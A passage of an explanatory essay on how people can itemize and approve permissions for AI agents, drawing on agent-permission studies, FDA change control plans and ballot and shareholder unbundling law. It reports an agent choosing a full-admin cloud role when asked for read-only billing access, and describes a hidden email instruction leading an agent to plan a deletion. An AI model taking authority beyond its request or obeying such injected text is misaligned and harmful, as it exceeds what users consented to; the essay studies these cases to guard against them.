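Sixteen people also tried ConLeash alongside a conventional interface, completing three tasks with each. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with the conventional buttons. Every lasting permission in ConLeash had a boundary, while the conventional ones covered the whole tool. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. In three further tasks, the participants wrote 48 prohibitions, and ConLeash enforced 45. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. The study was small, and its results are better evidence of what people will choose than of how much harm the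 narrower permissions would prevent.

ConLeash would produce only part of the shop owner's list. Its four parts don't include an amount of money, so they don't distinguish a $50 payment from a $5,000 one. It also can't express time limits, such as "allow for today", or conditions that depend on the setting, such as whether a meeting guest works for the company. A language model describes each call before the fixed rules apply, and if the description is wrong, the rules will consistently give the wrong answer. Li and colleagues assume that the tools are not malicious.

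### Translating tools into plain consequences

A shop owner may want to know whether the agent can spend her money, and she could not learn this from a list of folders and network addresses. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Ting Yan tested whether a language model could translate tool descriptions into consequences that people recognise, such as spending, sending or deleting.

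The model read each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, then labelled what the tool could do, which kinds of sensitive data it handled, and whether it affected other people, money or the physical world. Three people had independently labelled the same tools. On 100 tools that Yan had not used to refine the instructions, the model's action labels exactly matched the human labels in 69.0 percent of cases, and it got the main action right in 90.0 percent.

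For 21 of the 100 tools, the model identified the main action but missed a secondary one or added one that did not belong. Missing a secondary action is a serious error in an inventory, because an unwanted power is more likely to be a side effect of a tool than to be its main purpose. The test set included ambiguous and high-stakes tools by design, so the error rate on ordinary tools may be lower.

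Yan also found that, because of the model's mistakes, a user's rule of "never" for one kind of action would have failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced this to 11 percent, but the model was confident about many of its errors. When Yan ran ten difficult tools through the model ten times each, five of them received different action labels on different runs, while ten clear tools got the same labels every time. These errors did not affect Yan's separate user study, which used labels that researchers had checked in advance.

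A translation like this can produce a useful first draft, but someone should then check whether each tool does anything beyond its main action. The purchasing agent's "create order" tool, for example, might also save a payment method or sign the shop up for repeat deliveries. Yan's model would detect such effects only if they appeared in the tool's description or inputs.

### Lists of planned changes for AI medical devices

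Institutions have more experience with lists that a specialist reviews before giving approval. For example, makers of AI medical devices normally need new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they change a device significantly. A maker can instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes it lists without applying again.

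The plan resembles a set of standing permissions that the maker requests and the FDA approves. But most of the changes improve a device's performance or make it work with new equipment, and all must stay within its intended use. The plans are a model for writing a list, but they offer no direct evidence about how approvers handle requests for more AI authority.

The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. It also explains when a change still requires a new application and includes a flowchart for deciding (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Makers do not have to submit a plan, and the guidance is not legally binding.

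The previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommended that makers give a reason for every change and include only a limited number, each specific enough to test. They should say whether software or a person will carry out each change, how often it will happen, and whether it will apply to every device or vary between hospitals or patients. They must leave out any change that fails its test if they cannot resolve the failure. Makers who want to alter an authorised plan should mark the differences from the old version where feasible.

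In a 2025 webinar, FDA's *Final Guidance*, agency staff recommended a table that links each change to its tests. They also asked makers to compare the unmodified device with a version that includes only one change, repeat this for every change, and then assess all the changes together. The same exercise would help the shop owner see what an uncapped credential and a free choice of suppliers do in combination.

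One of their examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the maker increase the system's speed as long as accuracy stays above a set level. A version that works 20 percent faster and is just as accurate needs no new application, but using the system with a different dose of the imaging drug requires one because that change is not in the plan.

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, the FDA may approve a plan for future changes to a device only if the device remains safe and effective without those changes. If the maker can't fix problems with the plan, the FDA may still authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan, so patients can still benefit from it.

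Few makers had used the procedure by the end of 2024. Of the 1,016 AI devices the agency had authorised by then, Carvalho et al. (2025) counted 15 with a plan. This understates uptake, because the total includes devices from before December 2022, when Congress wrote the plans into law. It is unclear how well the procedure would suit agents. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August 2026 on devices that use generative AI. The paper also covers agentic systems and suggests that scrutiny could depend partly on a device's autonomy, but it does not set policy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

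### How fine an item should be

If items are too broad, approvers have to grant more than the task needs. For example, suppose an agent needs calendar events from January 1 to February 15, 2026, a span of 46 days. If the application measures access in months, as Sharma and Grossman allow, the user must grant all of January and February, which is 59 days. The agent then gets 13 extra days of access that nobody intended to grant.

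Very narrow items also have a drawback, because someone must read them all. ConLeash can replace separate permissions for two files with one for the folder that contains them. The user then answers fewer questions, but she has also approved access to any file that someone later puts in that folder.

A reasonable rule is to give two powers separate rows if the approver could grant one without the other and they differ in any detail that the list records. Under this rule, the uncapped credential in the shop's request needs more than one row. Stripe's one-time cards can carry separate limits on amount and merchant, so the owner could restrict whom the agent pays and still leave the amount open. Powers that can't exist separately should stay in one row. Ordering flour and telling the supplier that the shop wants flour belong together, because the agent can't do the first without the second. Revealing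 what else the shop buys belongs in a separate row, because the order doesn't require it.

It is better to leave amounts and expiry dates blank for the approver to fill in. Limits of $500 and $5,000, for example, are two values of the same item, and listing every possible limit would be pointless.

When the right level of detail is unclear, too much is safer than too little, because someone can combine rows later, but a power that never had its own row is much harder to notice. The inventory does not have to match the questions that approvers eventually answer.

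### Who should write the list

The requester usually knows the system best and should write the first draft. But a requester who gains from a rider has little reason to describe it clearly, and even an honest one may overlook powers that the task doesn't use. The requester may also be the AI system itself. AC4A has a mode in which a language model works out which permissions an agent lacks and grants them without asking anyone. Sharma and Grossman say this mode provides no security beyond a log, since an attacker could manipulate the model. They recommend it only for experiments or for cases where checking the log afterwards is enough.

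Automated tools still depend on the requester, because they often start from the requester's own descriptions. AC4A relies on the application to report what each call touches. Yan's model reads text that the tool's developer supplied, and Yan points out that no central authority verifies such text for MCP tools. A developer could give a dangerous tool a harmless name, or hide instructions to the model in its description. Yan did not test the model on either case.

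A second person should therefore draw up their own list without using the requester's draft. They could start from the credentials the system would hold, the settings of each account, and what happens when a test copy of the system tries something it should not be able to do. The requester then needs to explain any power that appears only on the second list. In a company, the security team could do this work. The FDA's reviewers do something similar when they send a plan back for revision.

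A shop owner with no security team can still get some of the information from parties other than the developer. The company that issues the payment credential can tell her the credential's spending limit, its expiry date and which merchants it works with. If the company says there is no limit and no expiry date, she should put that on the list, even if the developer's screen describes the feature only as overnight restocking.

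## Deciding which items need their own vote

The owner's list has nine new powers, but she may not need a separate question for each. Some changes are trivial, and others are so closely connected that she could not sensibly accept one and refuse another. But a requester who alone decides which powers share a question can hide a rider in a group.

Courts and regulators have long made similar decisions, though about ballot measures and shareholder votes and not about AI systems. Their rules range from lenient to strict:

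- A question may contain anything that belongs to one subject.
- The parts of a question need a functional link or a close relation.
- Each separate matter gets its own vote, even if it is related to the others.
- Parts get separate votes wherever approvers could reasonably want to answer them differently.

### One subject per measure

Twenty-four US states let citizens propose laws or constitutional amendments for a statewide vote, and 18 of them limit each proposal to one subject, according to *Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative* (Marshfield, 2026). About 30 state constitutions also have a separate-vote rule, which requires that voters be able to vote on each amendment separately. Courts usually say both rules are meant to prevent confusion and to stop drafters from forcing one vote on unrelated matters.

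Neither rule defines where one subject or amendment ends and the next begins. The Supreme Court of California had to decide this in *Californians for Open Primary v. McPherson* (2006). In 2004, a citizens' initiative proposed primaries in which people could vote for any candidate, regardless of party. The legislature responded with a rival amendment that would guarantee each party's primary winner a place in the general election. It added an unrelated change that would use money from the sale of surplus state property to repay bonds. The initiative's supporters said this made the measure more attractive by appearing to save voters millions of dollars.

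The court held that all parts of an amendment must be "reasonably germane to a common theme, purpose, or subject", and rejected the legislature's argument that the separate-vote rule protected its right to package amendments as it liked. The parts do not have to depend on each other or be closely related, but the subject can't be as broad as "government" or "public welfare". An amendment combining primaries and property sales failed even this lenient test.

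The best argument for leniency is that a reform may have many details that only work together. If voters had to approve each detail separately, they could defeat one and make the rest useless. Wisconsin's supreme court made this point in 1882, when it upheld an amendment that moved the legislature from annual to biennial sessions and also changed terms of office and election dates. The California court also reasoned that citizens' initiatives in the state only had to meet the lenient test, and it saw no sign that anyone had meant to hold the legislature to a stricter one.

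The test's weakness is that its result depends on how broadly someone describes the subject. The legal scholars Robert Cooter and Michael Gilbert, whom Marshfield cites, observe that any two provisions fit under one subject if the description is broad enough. The purchasing agent's developer could describe the subject as "buying for the shop" and put all nine powers in one question.

### A functional link between the parts

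Some courts have required a tighter connection. In 1900 Mississippi's supreme court held that provisions needed separate votes if each could stand alone. It struck down an amendment that introduced popular elections for both supreme court and trial judges, because a voter might want to elect one group and not the other. The court abandoned this test in 1914. In 1934 Arizona's supreme court allowed a package only if its parts "should stand or fall as a whole".

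Oregon's supreme court revived the strict approach in 1998. It required separate votes on constitutional changes that are substantive and not closely related, reasoning that amending a constitution is more serious than passing an ordinary law. In 2002 it applied the test to term limits that voters had approved ten years earlier. The court found that limits for state offices and limits for federal offices were related, but not closely enough, and it struck down the state limits. In 2006 the Supreme Court of California counted at least 19 rulings over the previous 100 years that had found separate-vote violations, most of them from the last eight years.

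A functional test keeps the working parts of a design together and removes unrelated additions. It is less useful against a rider that resembles the benefit. An uncapped credential is closely related to paying for overnight orders, but so is one with a $500 limit, so a close relation does not show that the benefit needs the power in the form requested.

### Apple's four amendments

Whether the parts are related matters less in the rule for shareholder votes at US public companies. Since 1992 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required voting forms to identify each separate matter, "whether or not related to or conditioned on the approval of other matters". Shareholders must be able to approve or reject each one, or abstain.

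A federal district judge in New York, Richard Sullivan, applied the rule in *Greenlight Capital, L.P. et al v. Apple, Inc* (2013). Apple had asked its shareholders to approve four changes to its articles of incorporation in a single vote:

- removing some language on directors' terms, so that the company could adopt majority voting in board elections
- ending the board's power to issue preferred stock, which carries greater rights than common stock, without asking shareholders
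- giving common stock a par value of $0.00001 a share, which would reduce state fees
- making conforming changes, such as deleting obsolete provisions

The investment firm Greenlight Capital, which owned 1.3 million Apple shares, supported at least two of these changes but opposed the one on preferred stock. Its head, David Einhorn, had urged Apple in 2012 to issue preferred shares to existing shareholders. Greenlight asked Apple to drop the change or split the proposal, and sued when Apple declined.

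Sullivan explained that the SEC's rule is meant to let shareholders tell the board what they think of each matter and to keep them from having to approve matters they would reject in a separate vote. He rejected all five of Apple's defences.

Apple argued that shareholders faced only one question, whether to amend the articles. Sullivan replied that the proposal contained four amendments, and that if amending the same document made them one matter, the rule would prohibit only the most extreme bundles. Apple also pointed out that many other companies had combined similar amendments, but no court had found those proposals lawful, and an unchallenged practice may still break the rule. The SEC had seen the proposal and not objected, but that did not help Apple either. Under SEC regulations, reviewing a voting form does not amount to approving it, and Sullivan had to reach his own judgement anyway.

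The fourth defence relied on an exception for "ministerial or technical" changes, which companies may combine because they do not alter shareholders' substantive rights. Apple claimed that even the change on preferred stock was immaterial, since the board would not issue such stock without consulting shareholders. Sullivan answered that the board would still have the power to issue it, even if it chose not to. He found the other three changes a closer question, but Apple had undermined its case by calling the par value change immaterial and then saying that delaying it would be a serious financial burden. A shareholder who opposed the preferred stock change therefore had to vote for it or risk losing other changes that Apple itself described as valuable.

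Finally, Apple argued that all four amendments favoured shareholders, so it had not used a popular change to get a harmful one passed. Sullivan held that shareholders decide for themselves what is good for them. Even a bundle put together with good intentions would hide how many shareholders supported each part.

Five days before the annual meeting, Judge Sullivan issued a preliminary injunction that barred Apple from accepting or certifying votes on the proposal. For a preliminary injunction, he had to find only that the shareholders would probably win. Apple estimated that a special vote would cost about $3 million, which he called a tiny sum for a company worth around $400 billion.

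An AI developer could naturally use two of Apple's defences. It could describe nine powers as one change to a settings file, or promise not to use a power that the request would give its system. Sullivan's answers apply well here too. Calling the powers one change describes the paperwork, and the system would still have the power whatever the developer promised.

### The SEC staff's later guidance

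According to *SEC Staff Issues Further Guidance on the Proxy “Unbundling” Rule*, a note by the law firm Davis Polk, the Apple decision showed how unclear the rule was. The SEC's guidance, *Exchange Act Rule 14a-4(a)(3)* (2014), explains when the staff would accept a combined vote.

Matters can share a vote if they are so "inextricably intertwined" that they are effectively one. In the staff's example, holders of preferred stock accept a lower dividend in exchange for a later maturity date. Both are basic financial terms of the same stock, and each is the only thing given in return for the other. But two matters aren't intertwined just because a company negotiated them together with a third party, or because one side considers a term essential to the deal. By the same reasoning, a developer could not put the uncapped credential and overnight restocking to a single vote just because its contract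 with a payment company mentions both.

The staff also allow any number of immaterial changes to accompany one material change. They are more lenient here than Sullivan, who doubted that a company could attach technical matters to a material one. A change is material if it substantively affects shareholders' rights. Even an immaterial change needs its own vote if managers have reason to believe that shareholders would want to vote on it separately.

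A broader exception lets a company put several changes to a stock compensation plan in a single proposal, even if each is material. The staff's example combines more shares, higher maximum pay, a new kind of award and a longer term. An AI developer might want a similar exception for "changes to the agent's plan", but it would let more money, wider permissions and a later expiry date pass in one vote.

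The SEC's *Exchange Act Rule 14a-4(a)(3)* (2015), which updated staff guidance on mergers, requires a separate vote if a merger would bring in a material change to the rules of the company whose shares investors will hold, such as a supermajority voting requirement. The companies may still make the merger conditional on approval of that change, as long as they state this on the voting form. A separate vote therefore does not stop a requester from withholding the benefit if the item is rejected.

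In September 2026 the SEC proposed changing another part of the same rule, on when a company may vote on a shareholder's behalf on matters missing from the voting form. Shareholders could refuse this authority by ticking a box, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Shareholder Proposal Rule and Modernize Proxy Solicitation* (2026). The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) lists a separate box for each proposal as one alternative, which raises the question of how finely to divide a grant of authority.

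### What approvers would want to answer separately

The staff considers whether shareholders would want to express a separate view on each item. Many courts apply a similar test to citizens' initiatives, asking whether a reasonable voter who supports one part would also support the rest. If such a voter could accept one part and reject another, the measure may have to come off the ballot.

This test addresses the harm of bundling more directly than the others, but judges can usually imagine a voter who would support one part of a measure and oppose another. Florida's supreme court rejected a one-sentence initiative that would have stopped any "law or contract" from limiting patients' choice of health care provider. The judges reasoned that a voter might object to limits imposed by law but accept those in private contracts. Marshfield points out that hardly any initiative could survive this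 reasoning.

In *A Theory of Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule* (2010), Cooter and Gilbert proposed using voters' actual preferences to decide which provisions need separate votes. Two provisions should be voted on separately if most voters have separable preferences on them, meaning that their view of one doesn't depend on whether the other passes. Courts could hear evidence on this, such as survey data. Courts have not adopted the idea, and critics call it impractical.

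Testing whether preferences are separable may be more practical for a software company, which can survey its customers before it designs an approval screen. It could ask shop owners whether they would let an agent add suppliers if the agent notified them each time, and then whether they would allow this without notices. Owners who give the same answer both times have separable preferences on these two items. If many change their answer, separate votes could produce a combination that they do not want.

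Gilbert also distinguishes riders from vote trades, although courts often call both "logrolling". In a vote trade, which is logrolling in the strict sense, proposals that would each fail alone pass together because different groups want different parts. The difference matters because splitting a vote trade can defeat proposals worth passing.

Suppose the heads of sales, legal and finance vote by majority on two new permissions for an AI system. Sales wants it to email customers, and legal wants it to search contracts. Each permission is worth 5 points to the department that wants it and −2 to each of the others. Both fail 1-2 in separate votes, but they pass 2-1 as a package because sales and legal each gain 3 points while finance loses 4. The package leaves the three departments 2 points better off in total. But if each permission were worth only 3 points to the department that wants it,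 as in Câmara and Eguia's example, the package would still pass and leave them 2 points worse off.

Splitting a rider from a popular item doesn't harm a majority in this way, because the popular item would pass anyway. The extra powers in the shop's request look like riders, since the owner wants none of them and the developer gains if they are included. If several departments assembled a request, it may be a vote trade, and its approvers should find out who wants each part before they divide it.

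### How consistently judges apply the rules

If "subject" had a clear meaning, a judge's politics would not affect who wins these cases. John Matsusaka and Richard Hasen concluded in *Aggressive Enforcement of the Single Subject Rule* (2010) that political inclinations play "a huge, perhaps dominant role" in judges' decisions. Judges' views of an initiative's policy were strongly connected to whether they found that it covered one subject. Decisions were more predictable in Washington State, where courts require only a "rational unity" among the parts. Gilbert's own 2011 study found that the law has some influence, which is compatible with politics having a large role.

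Two Arizona cases show how much room the rules leave for interpretation. In 2004 the state's supreme court struck down an initiative that would have ended public funding of political campaigns and moved the money of the commission that ran it to the state's general fund. The court found the two changes too loosely connected for a single vote. In 2026 the legislature proposed an amendment covering voter qualifications, voter identification, ballot counting and campaign finance, among other things. A judge found these changes "topically related" because each aimed to improve election integrity (Fischer, *Judge allows comprehensive election measure to proceed*, 2026). The state's supreme court also let the measure go to voters (Fischer, *Court rules proposed election-law changes can go to Arizona voters*, 2026).

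The challenger, a city councilman, called parts of the Arizona measure bait. The measure would require voters in state elections to be citizens, which a 2004 law already did, and would add an identification requirement that might make voting by mail harder. If he was right, the identification requirement was a rider, and the citizenship provision, which was popular but changed nothing, was helping it pass.

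A Missouri judge was stricter the same year, keeping an initiative off the ballot although its sponsors said that every provision protected citizens' power to make laws, according to Associated Press' *Missouri court rejects petition proposing protections for laws passed by citizen initiative* (2026). The sponsors planned to appeal. Colorado's supreme court rejected two redistricting initiatives for combining subjects, as Morse (2026) reports in *Colorado Justices Reject Redistricting Ballot Measures*. Sharing a purpose therefore doesn't guarantee that provisions can be put to a single vote. The contrast between these states doesn't prove that any of the judges were biased, because the states have different constitutions and precedents.

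### The dispute over strict enforcement

Marshfield argues that strict enforcement of the single-subject rule does more harm than good. He examined 63 state constitutional convention debates, beginning in 1837, and found that the rule had narrower aims than courts often claim. Courts justify strict enforcement by saying that the rule has always prohibited every kind of logrolling. Legislators at the time spent much of their effort on laws for particular towns, companies or individuals, which by one estimate made up about 90 percent of the laws Indiana's legislature passed in 1849 and 1850. Legislators traded votes for these favours, and states adopted the rule largely to stop them. Delegates also wanted to make a growing mass of uncatalogued statutes easier to follow. States began to apply the rule to citizens' initiatives only in 1912, without much thought about whether it suited them.

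Marshfield also believes that voters need less protection than judges assume. He cites research that found that voters facing five complex insurance initiatives, hundreds of pages in all, used cues from the campaigns to vote reliably for what they wanted. A package may also be better than the status quo even if some of its parts are unpopular. When a court strikes down such a package, voters lose an improvement that most of them would have chosen.

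Courts that enforce the rule strictly reply that voters who can only accept or reject a whole bundle have no meaningful choice about its parts. The shop owner's case supports them. She would be right to accept the bundle, but the extra powers would still cancel nearly all the benefit she gets from restocking.

Marshfield's evidence about voters also comes with a condition that few authority grants meet. He says that referendums register majority preferences accurately when the campaign is competitive and gives voters plenty of cues. A shop owner hears no such campaign. A board may hear from its own security team, but it often hears mainly from the people who want the system.

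His history gives some support to treating AI requests strictly. He would have courts defer to sponsors on general public policy but scrutinize measures that grant private or local benefits more closely. A request to give one developer's system access to a customer's money is closer to a private favour than to a general law.

His strongest argument against strict rules is that striking down a whole measure does damage, and itemized approval avoids much of that damage. If a reviewer divides a request too finely, the approver has to answer an unnecessary question, but she can still approve everything.

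### Splitting a measure instead of rejecting it

Marshfield recommends that courts consider ordering separate ballot questions before they reject an initiative outright. In the McPherson case, a California appeals court had already split the legislature's amendment into Propositions 60 and 60A, and voters approved both in November 2004.

The Supreme Court of California later held that the appeals court should not have split the amendment. An amendment needs the support of two-thirds of each house before it reaches voters, and neither half had won that support on its own. If courts routinely split measures, two factions that each lacked two-thirds could combine their proposals, wait for a court to separate them, and get both onto the ballot. The judges nevertheless left both propositions in force because no legislator could have planned on this unusual remedy and voters had considered each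 proposition separately.

A company could create the same loophole if a review committee must approve requests before the board votes. If the company splits a request after the committee approves it, the board might receive an item that the committee would have refused if it had voted on that item separately. The company can avoid this by splitting the request first and having the committee vote on each item.

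### Four ballots for the purchasing agent

The table applies each rule to the nine powers in the shop's request. The groupings are one reasonable reading of the rules. The last row assumes an invented survey in which almost all shop owners refuse daytime payments, purchases other than stock, and handing the credential to another agent.

| Rule | Questions | Powers that share a question |
|---|---|---|
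| One subject | 1 | All nine, as "buying for the shop" |
| Functional link | 4 | Unchecked orders with all three payment powers; adding suppliers with sharing the shop's details and accepting terms |
| Each separate matter | 8 | Adding suppliers with sharing the shop's details |
| Approvers' views | 6 | As in the row above, plus the three powers that almost everyone refuses |

The single-subject ballot is the same package the developer originally offered. A reviewer who defined the subject as "overnight restocking" could remove daytime payments and non-stock purchases, but the credential would still have no limit.

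The functional ballot lets the owner refuse new suppliers and insist on notices. But if she wants the agent to place orders without her checking them, she must still let it pay any amount, at any hour, for anything. The ballot still bundles the most dangerous powers with the benefit she wants because they all involve paying for things.

Treating each matter separately solves this. One question can cover both adding a supplier and giving it the shop's address, because the supplier can't deliver without an address. That question should cover only the details a delivery requires. None of the nine powers is ministerial, because each affects the owner's money, information or control. Renaming the setting would be ministerial, so the developer could include it in any question.

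The survey reduces the ballot to six questions by combining three powers that almost all owners would refuse. An owner who wanted to grant only one of them would lose that choice, so the screen should let her open the group and answer each part. The developer might also reconsider requesting these powers at all.

The separate-matter rule is the best starting point for most authority grants because it does not depend on how broadly the requester describes the subject, and it requires the requester to show why two powers belong together. Evidence about approvers' views can then justify a shorter ballot. The courts' experience also suggests choosing the rule before the request arrives, because a reviewer who already likes the product may otherwise judge all its parts to be closely related.

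## Testing whether the benefit needs the authority

Requesters usually justify putting two powers in one question by saying the benefit depends on both. Approvers can check this with the removal test, which involves taking one item out of the request, trying to deliver the benefit without it, and comparing the result with what the full request achieves.

The approver should first write down what counts as delivering the benefit. For the shop, this could mean that by opening time the agent has ordered everything on the owner's reorder list at no more than the usual price. A developer who chose the standard after seeing the results could add "including orders above $500" and make the uncapped credential necessary by definition.

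Testers then run the agent with everything granted, because it will sometimes fail even with full authority. Next they remove one item, run the agent again under the same conditions, and restore the item before removing another. If a narrower version of an item exists, they should substitute that instead of removing the item entirely. For example, capping the agent's card at $500 a night shows whether it needs unlimited spending, while blocking all payments shows only that it has to pay for goods.

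### One hundred replayed nights

The shop doesn't have to risk real money. Testers can give the agent the stock records from 100 past nights and simulate the suppliers' replies. Suppose they get these invented results:

| What the agent may do | Successful nights out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Everything in the request | 96 |
| Everything, but with a capped card in place of the uncapped credential | 95 |
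| Everything except adding suppliers | 90 |
| Everything except sending orders | 0 |

The last result needs no statistics. Restocking overnight is impossible if the agent can't send orders, so this is a technical dependence.

The uncapped credential's one-night advantage may well be chance. Agents built on language models don't always act the same way, so the full request might score 95 or 97 on a second run. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about five extra successes with the capped credential to about seven extra with the uncapped one. The test therefore can't rule out a benefit from unlimited spending, but any benefit is probably small. The testers should also look at the night that failed, because if the order came to $620, a slightly higher cap would solve the problem.

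The six-night difference for new suppliers is harder to interpret. The same calculation gives an interval from one fewer success to 13 more, which includes zero. But the testers replayed the same nights, so they can compare the results night by night. If six nights got worse without new suppliers and none got better, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided only about 3 percent of the time. If eight got worse and two got better, the chance is about 11 percent. The testers may still be able to settle the question by looking at why the agent failed. If an existing supplier had run out of stock on all six nights, the agent clearly did better because it could go elsewhere.

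The owner may not need to settle it. She values overnight restocking at $300 a month, so if every successful night is worth the same to her, six nights in 96 are worth about $19 a month. She put the cost of letting the agent add suppliers at $90. Even a difference of 13 nights would be worth only about $41. The uncapped credential's seven extra successes would be worth about $22, and she put its cost at $150. She can therefore refuse both powers and keep nearly all the benefit.

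These results measure only the benefit. The uncapped credential did no damage in 100 replayed nights, but nobody tried to steal it.

### Permissions that can replace each other

Removing items one at a time can give the wrong answer when two items do the same job. Suppose the request also let the agent buy on credit from the shop's suppliers. If the testers take away the payment card, the agent uses credit and succeeds on 95 nights. If they take away credit instead, it uses the card and succeeds on 96. Both items look unnecessary, but an agent with neither can't buy anything.

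The owner could avoid this mistake by leaving each item out once the agent has managed without it. The result would then depend on the order of testing, because she would have to keep whichever of credit and the card she tested second.

It is better to look for the smallest set of permissions that suffices. The nine powers in the shop's original request form 512 combinations, so testing each on 100 nights would take 51,200 replays. That might be feasible with software for one purchasing agent, but each additional power doubles the number of replays. The search should also include narrower permissions that the requester left out, such as the capped card. Otherwise even the smallest set found could contain more authority than the task needs.

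### Computing the smallest set with MiniScope

Many online services publish enough information to find a small set of permissions without trying every combination. They use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an outside program access to an account without sharing a password. These services divide access into named permissions, called scopes, and list which operations each scope allows.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, use these lists to calculate which permissions an agent needs. Their system is one of the 21 designs that Michael and Roesner surveyed. The agent first submits a plan containing every operation it intends to perform. MiniScope then solves an integer program, a problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Here each permission v has a variable x(v), which is 1 if the user should grant the permission and 0 if not. MiniScope finds the values that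 minimise

total cost = sum of cost(v) × x(v)

on the condition that at least one chosen permission allows each operation in the plan. The cost of a permission is the number of operations it allows, so broad permissions cost more. If the user has already granted some permissions, MiniScope sets their variables to 1 and looks for the cheapest addition.

An invented example shows how MiniScope's method can grant less authority than choosing the narrowest permission for each operation. An agent needs to check a price and place an order. A "catalogue" permission allows three operations, including price checks, and an "orders" permission allows three others, including placing orders. A "restock" permission allows four operations, including both that the agent needs. Choosing the narrowest permission for each operation gives "catalogue" and "orders", which together allow six operations. MiniScope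 would choose "restock", which allows four.

Such choices are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorised in more than one way. Zhu and colleagues also asked language models to choose the permissions for synthetic tasks in ten real applications. Commercial models from 2025 matched MiniScope's answer 70 to 83 percent of the time, and open models 20 to 34 percent. MiniScope's calculations and checks added only 1 to 6 percent to the agent's running time.

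The researchers then examined connectors, the links through which ChatGPT and Claude reach a user's other accounts. They found six that requested more permissions than their advertised functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested permissions covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The interface only offered a way to read emails, but the permissions also allowed the agent to change and delete them. The companies may have changed these settings since.

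By default, MiniScope treats all operations as equally dangerous, so permission to read twelve kinds of record counts as more dangerous than permission to delete three. Developers can set different weights, but the result then depends on their judgement.

MiniScope also takes the agent's plan as given. In one example from the paper, an email contains a hidden instruction to delete the message after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope correctly determines that the plan now requires permission to delete, but the user has to notice that the task doesn't require it. A removal test can show that the permission is unnecessary, because an agent without it may find another way to finish the task.

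### When no set is clearly the smallest

Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For some tasks, two or more sets were each sufficient, and none allowed only part of what another allowed. This was true of 30 to 33 percent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's workplace services, and 3.2 percent of tasks built from Google's resources. Xu generated the tasks from the tables and did not observe working agents, so the rates in practice may differ.

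One of the Google tasks was to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, a data analysis service. One sufficient permission allows 286 operations, 144 of which can change something. Another, which Google labels read-only, allows 565 operations across many more services, but by Xu's count only 61 can change anything. MiniScope's standard cost measure would favour the first. A company that worries more about damaged data than about leaked data might prefer the second.

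Official risk ratings may not help identify the narrower of two permissions. For one task, either of two Microsoft permissions is enough. One reaches 355 endpoints (addresses where programs can request an operation) and the other reaches 11, but Microsoft gives both its highest privilege level.

Leaving the choice to the agent is also unreliable. Xu offered six leading models both minimal and larger sets and told them to grant as little additional authority as possible. The models chose a minimal set 99 percent of the time. But in 22 percent of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. The shop owner could then decide whether to let the agent use a card or buy on credit.

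### Predicting permissions from the task description

A company may want to set an agent's permissions before the agent has made a plan. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that predicts the permissions from a description of the task.

The evaluation used 600 synthetic tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task had a label listing the minimum permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. The full system grants a permission only if the department may hold it, the model predicts the task needs it, and no rule forbids the combination. For example, one rule stops most departments from reading a database and contacting outside web addresses in the same task.

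Noyan gave each permission between one and three points, depending on its risk. Compared with granting all 15 permissions every time, department limits alone removed 27.9 percent of the points, while the full system removed 84.4 percent. Few companies would grant every agent all 15 permissions, so this baseline overstates the system's benefit. The model removed 78 percent of the points that department limits left in place, which is a more realistic comparison. Both figures include the removal of some permissions that the tasks needed.

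The evaluation also shows that testing a system by removing only one part at a time could lead a company to discard a backup safeguard. Removing the rules on forbidden combinations from the full system made no difference, because the model had never let a forbidden combination through. When Noyan removed the model, the same rules reduced the risk points of three departments by 11.5 to 13.6 percent.

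### The request for read-only billing access

Some requests exceed the task so clearly that nobody needs to run a trial. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a case inside the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a cloud role that grants full administrative control over the account.

Claude Code was running in auto mode. The mode's classifier detected that the role would have granted different access from what the user had asked for, and stopped the action. Anthropic lists this as one of three incidents and says that in each one Claude either found a safer route or checked with the user.

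The words "read-only" and "billing" made the comparison easy because they limited both the action and the data. "Sort out the billing system" would have given the classifier much less information. Anthropic doesn't explain why Claude chose the role, so the incident is not good evidence that Claude wanted more power. The incident also doesn't show how often auto mode catches such mismatches. In the sessions that Li and colleagues replayed, auto mode missed nearly all the actions that exceeded earlier consent.

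### Whether people would take the benefit without the authority

The removal test shows whether a developer can deliver the benefit without an item. An approver may also want to know whether people would choose the version without it. Antitrust law has a test for this from cases about tying, where a seller refuses to supply one product unless the buyer takes another.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Jefferson Parish Hospital District No. 2 et al. v. Hyde* (1984) concerned a hospital near New Orleans that required surgical patients to use anaesthetists from a single firm. Edwin Hyde, an anaesthetist the hospital had refused to admit to its staff, sued. The hospital argued that it was selling one integrated service, since surgery requires anaesthesia.

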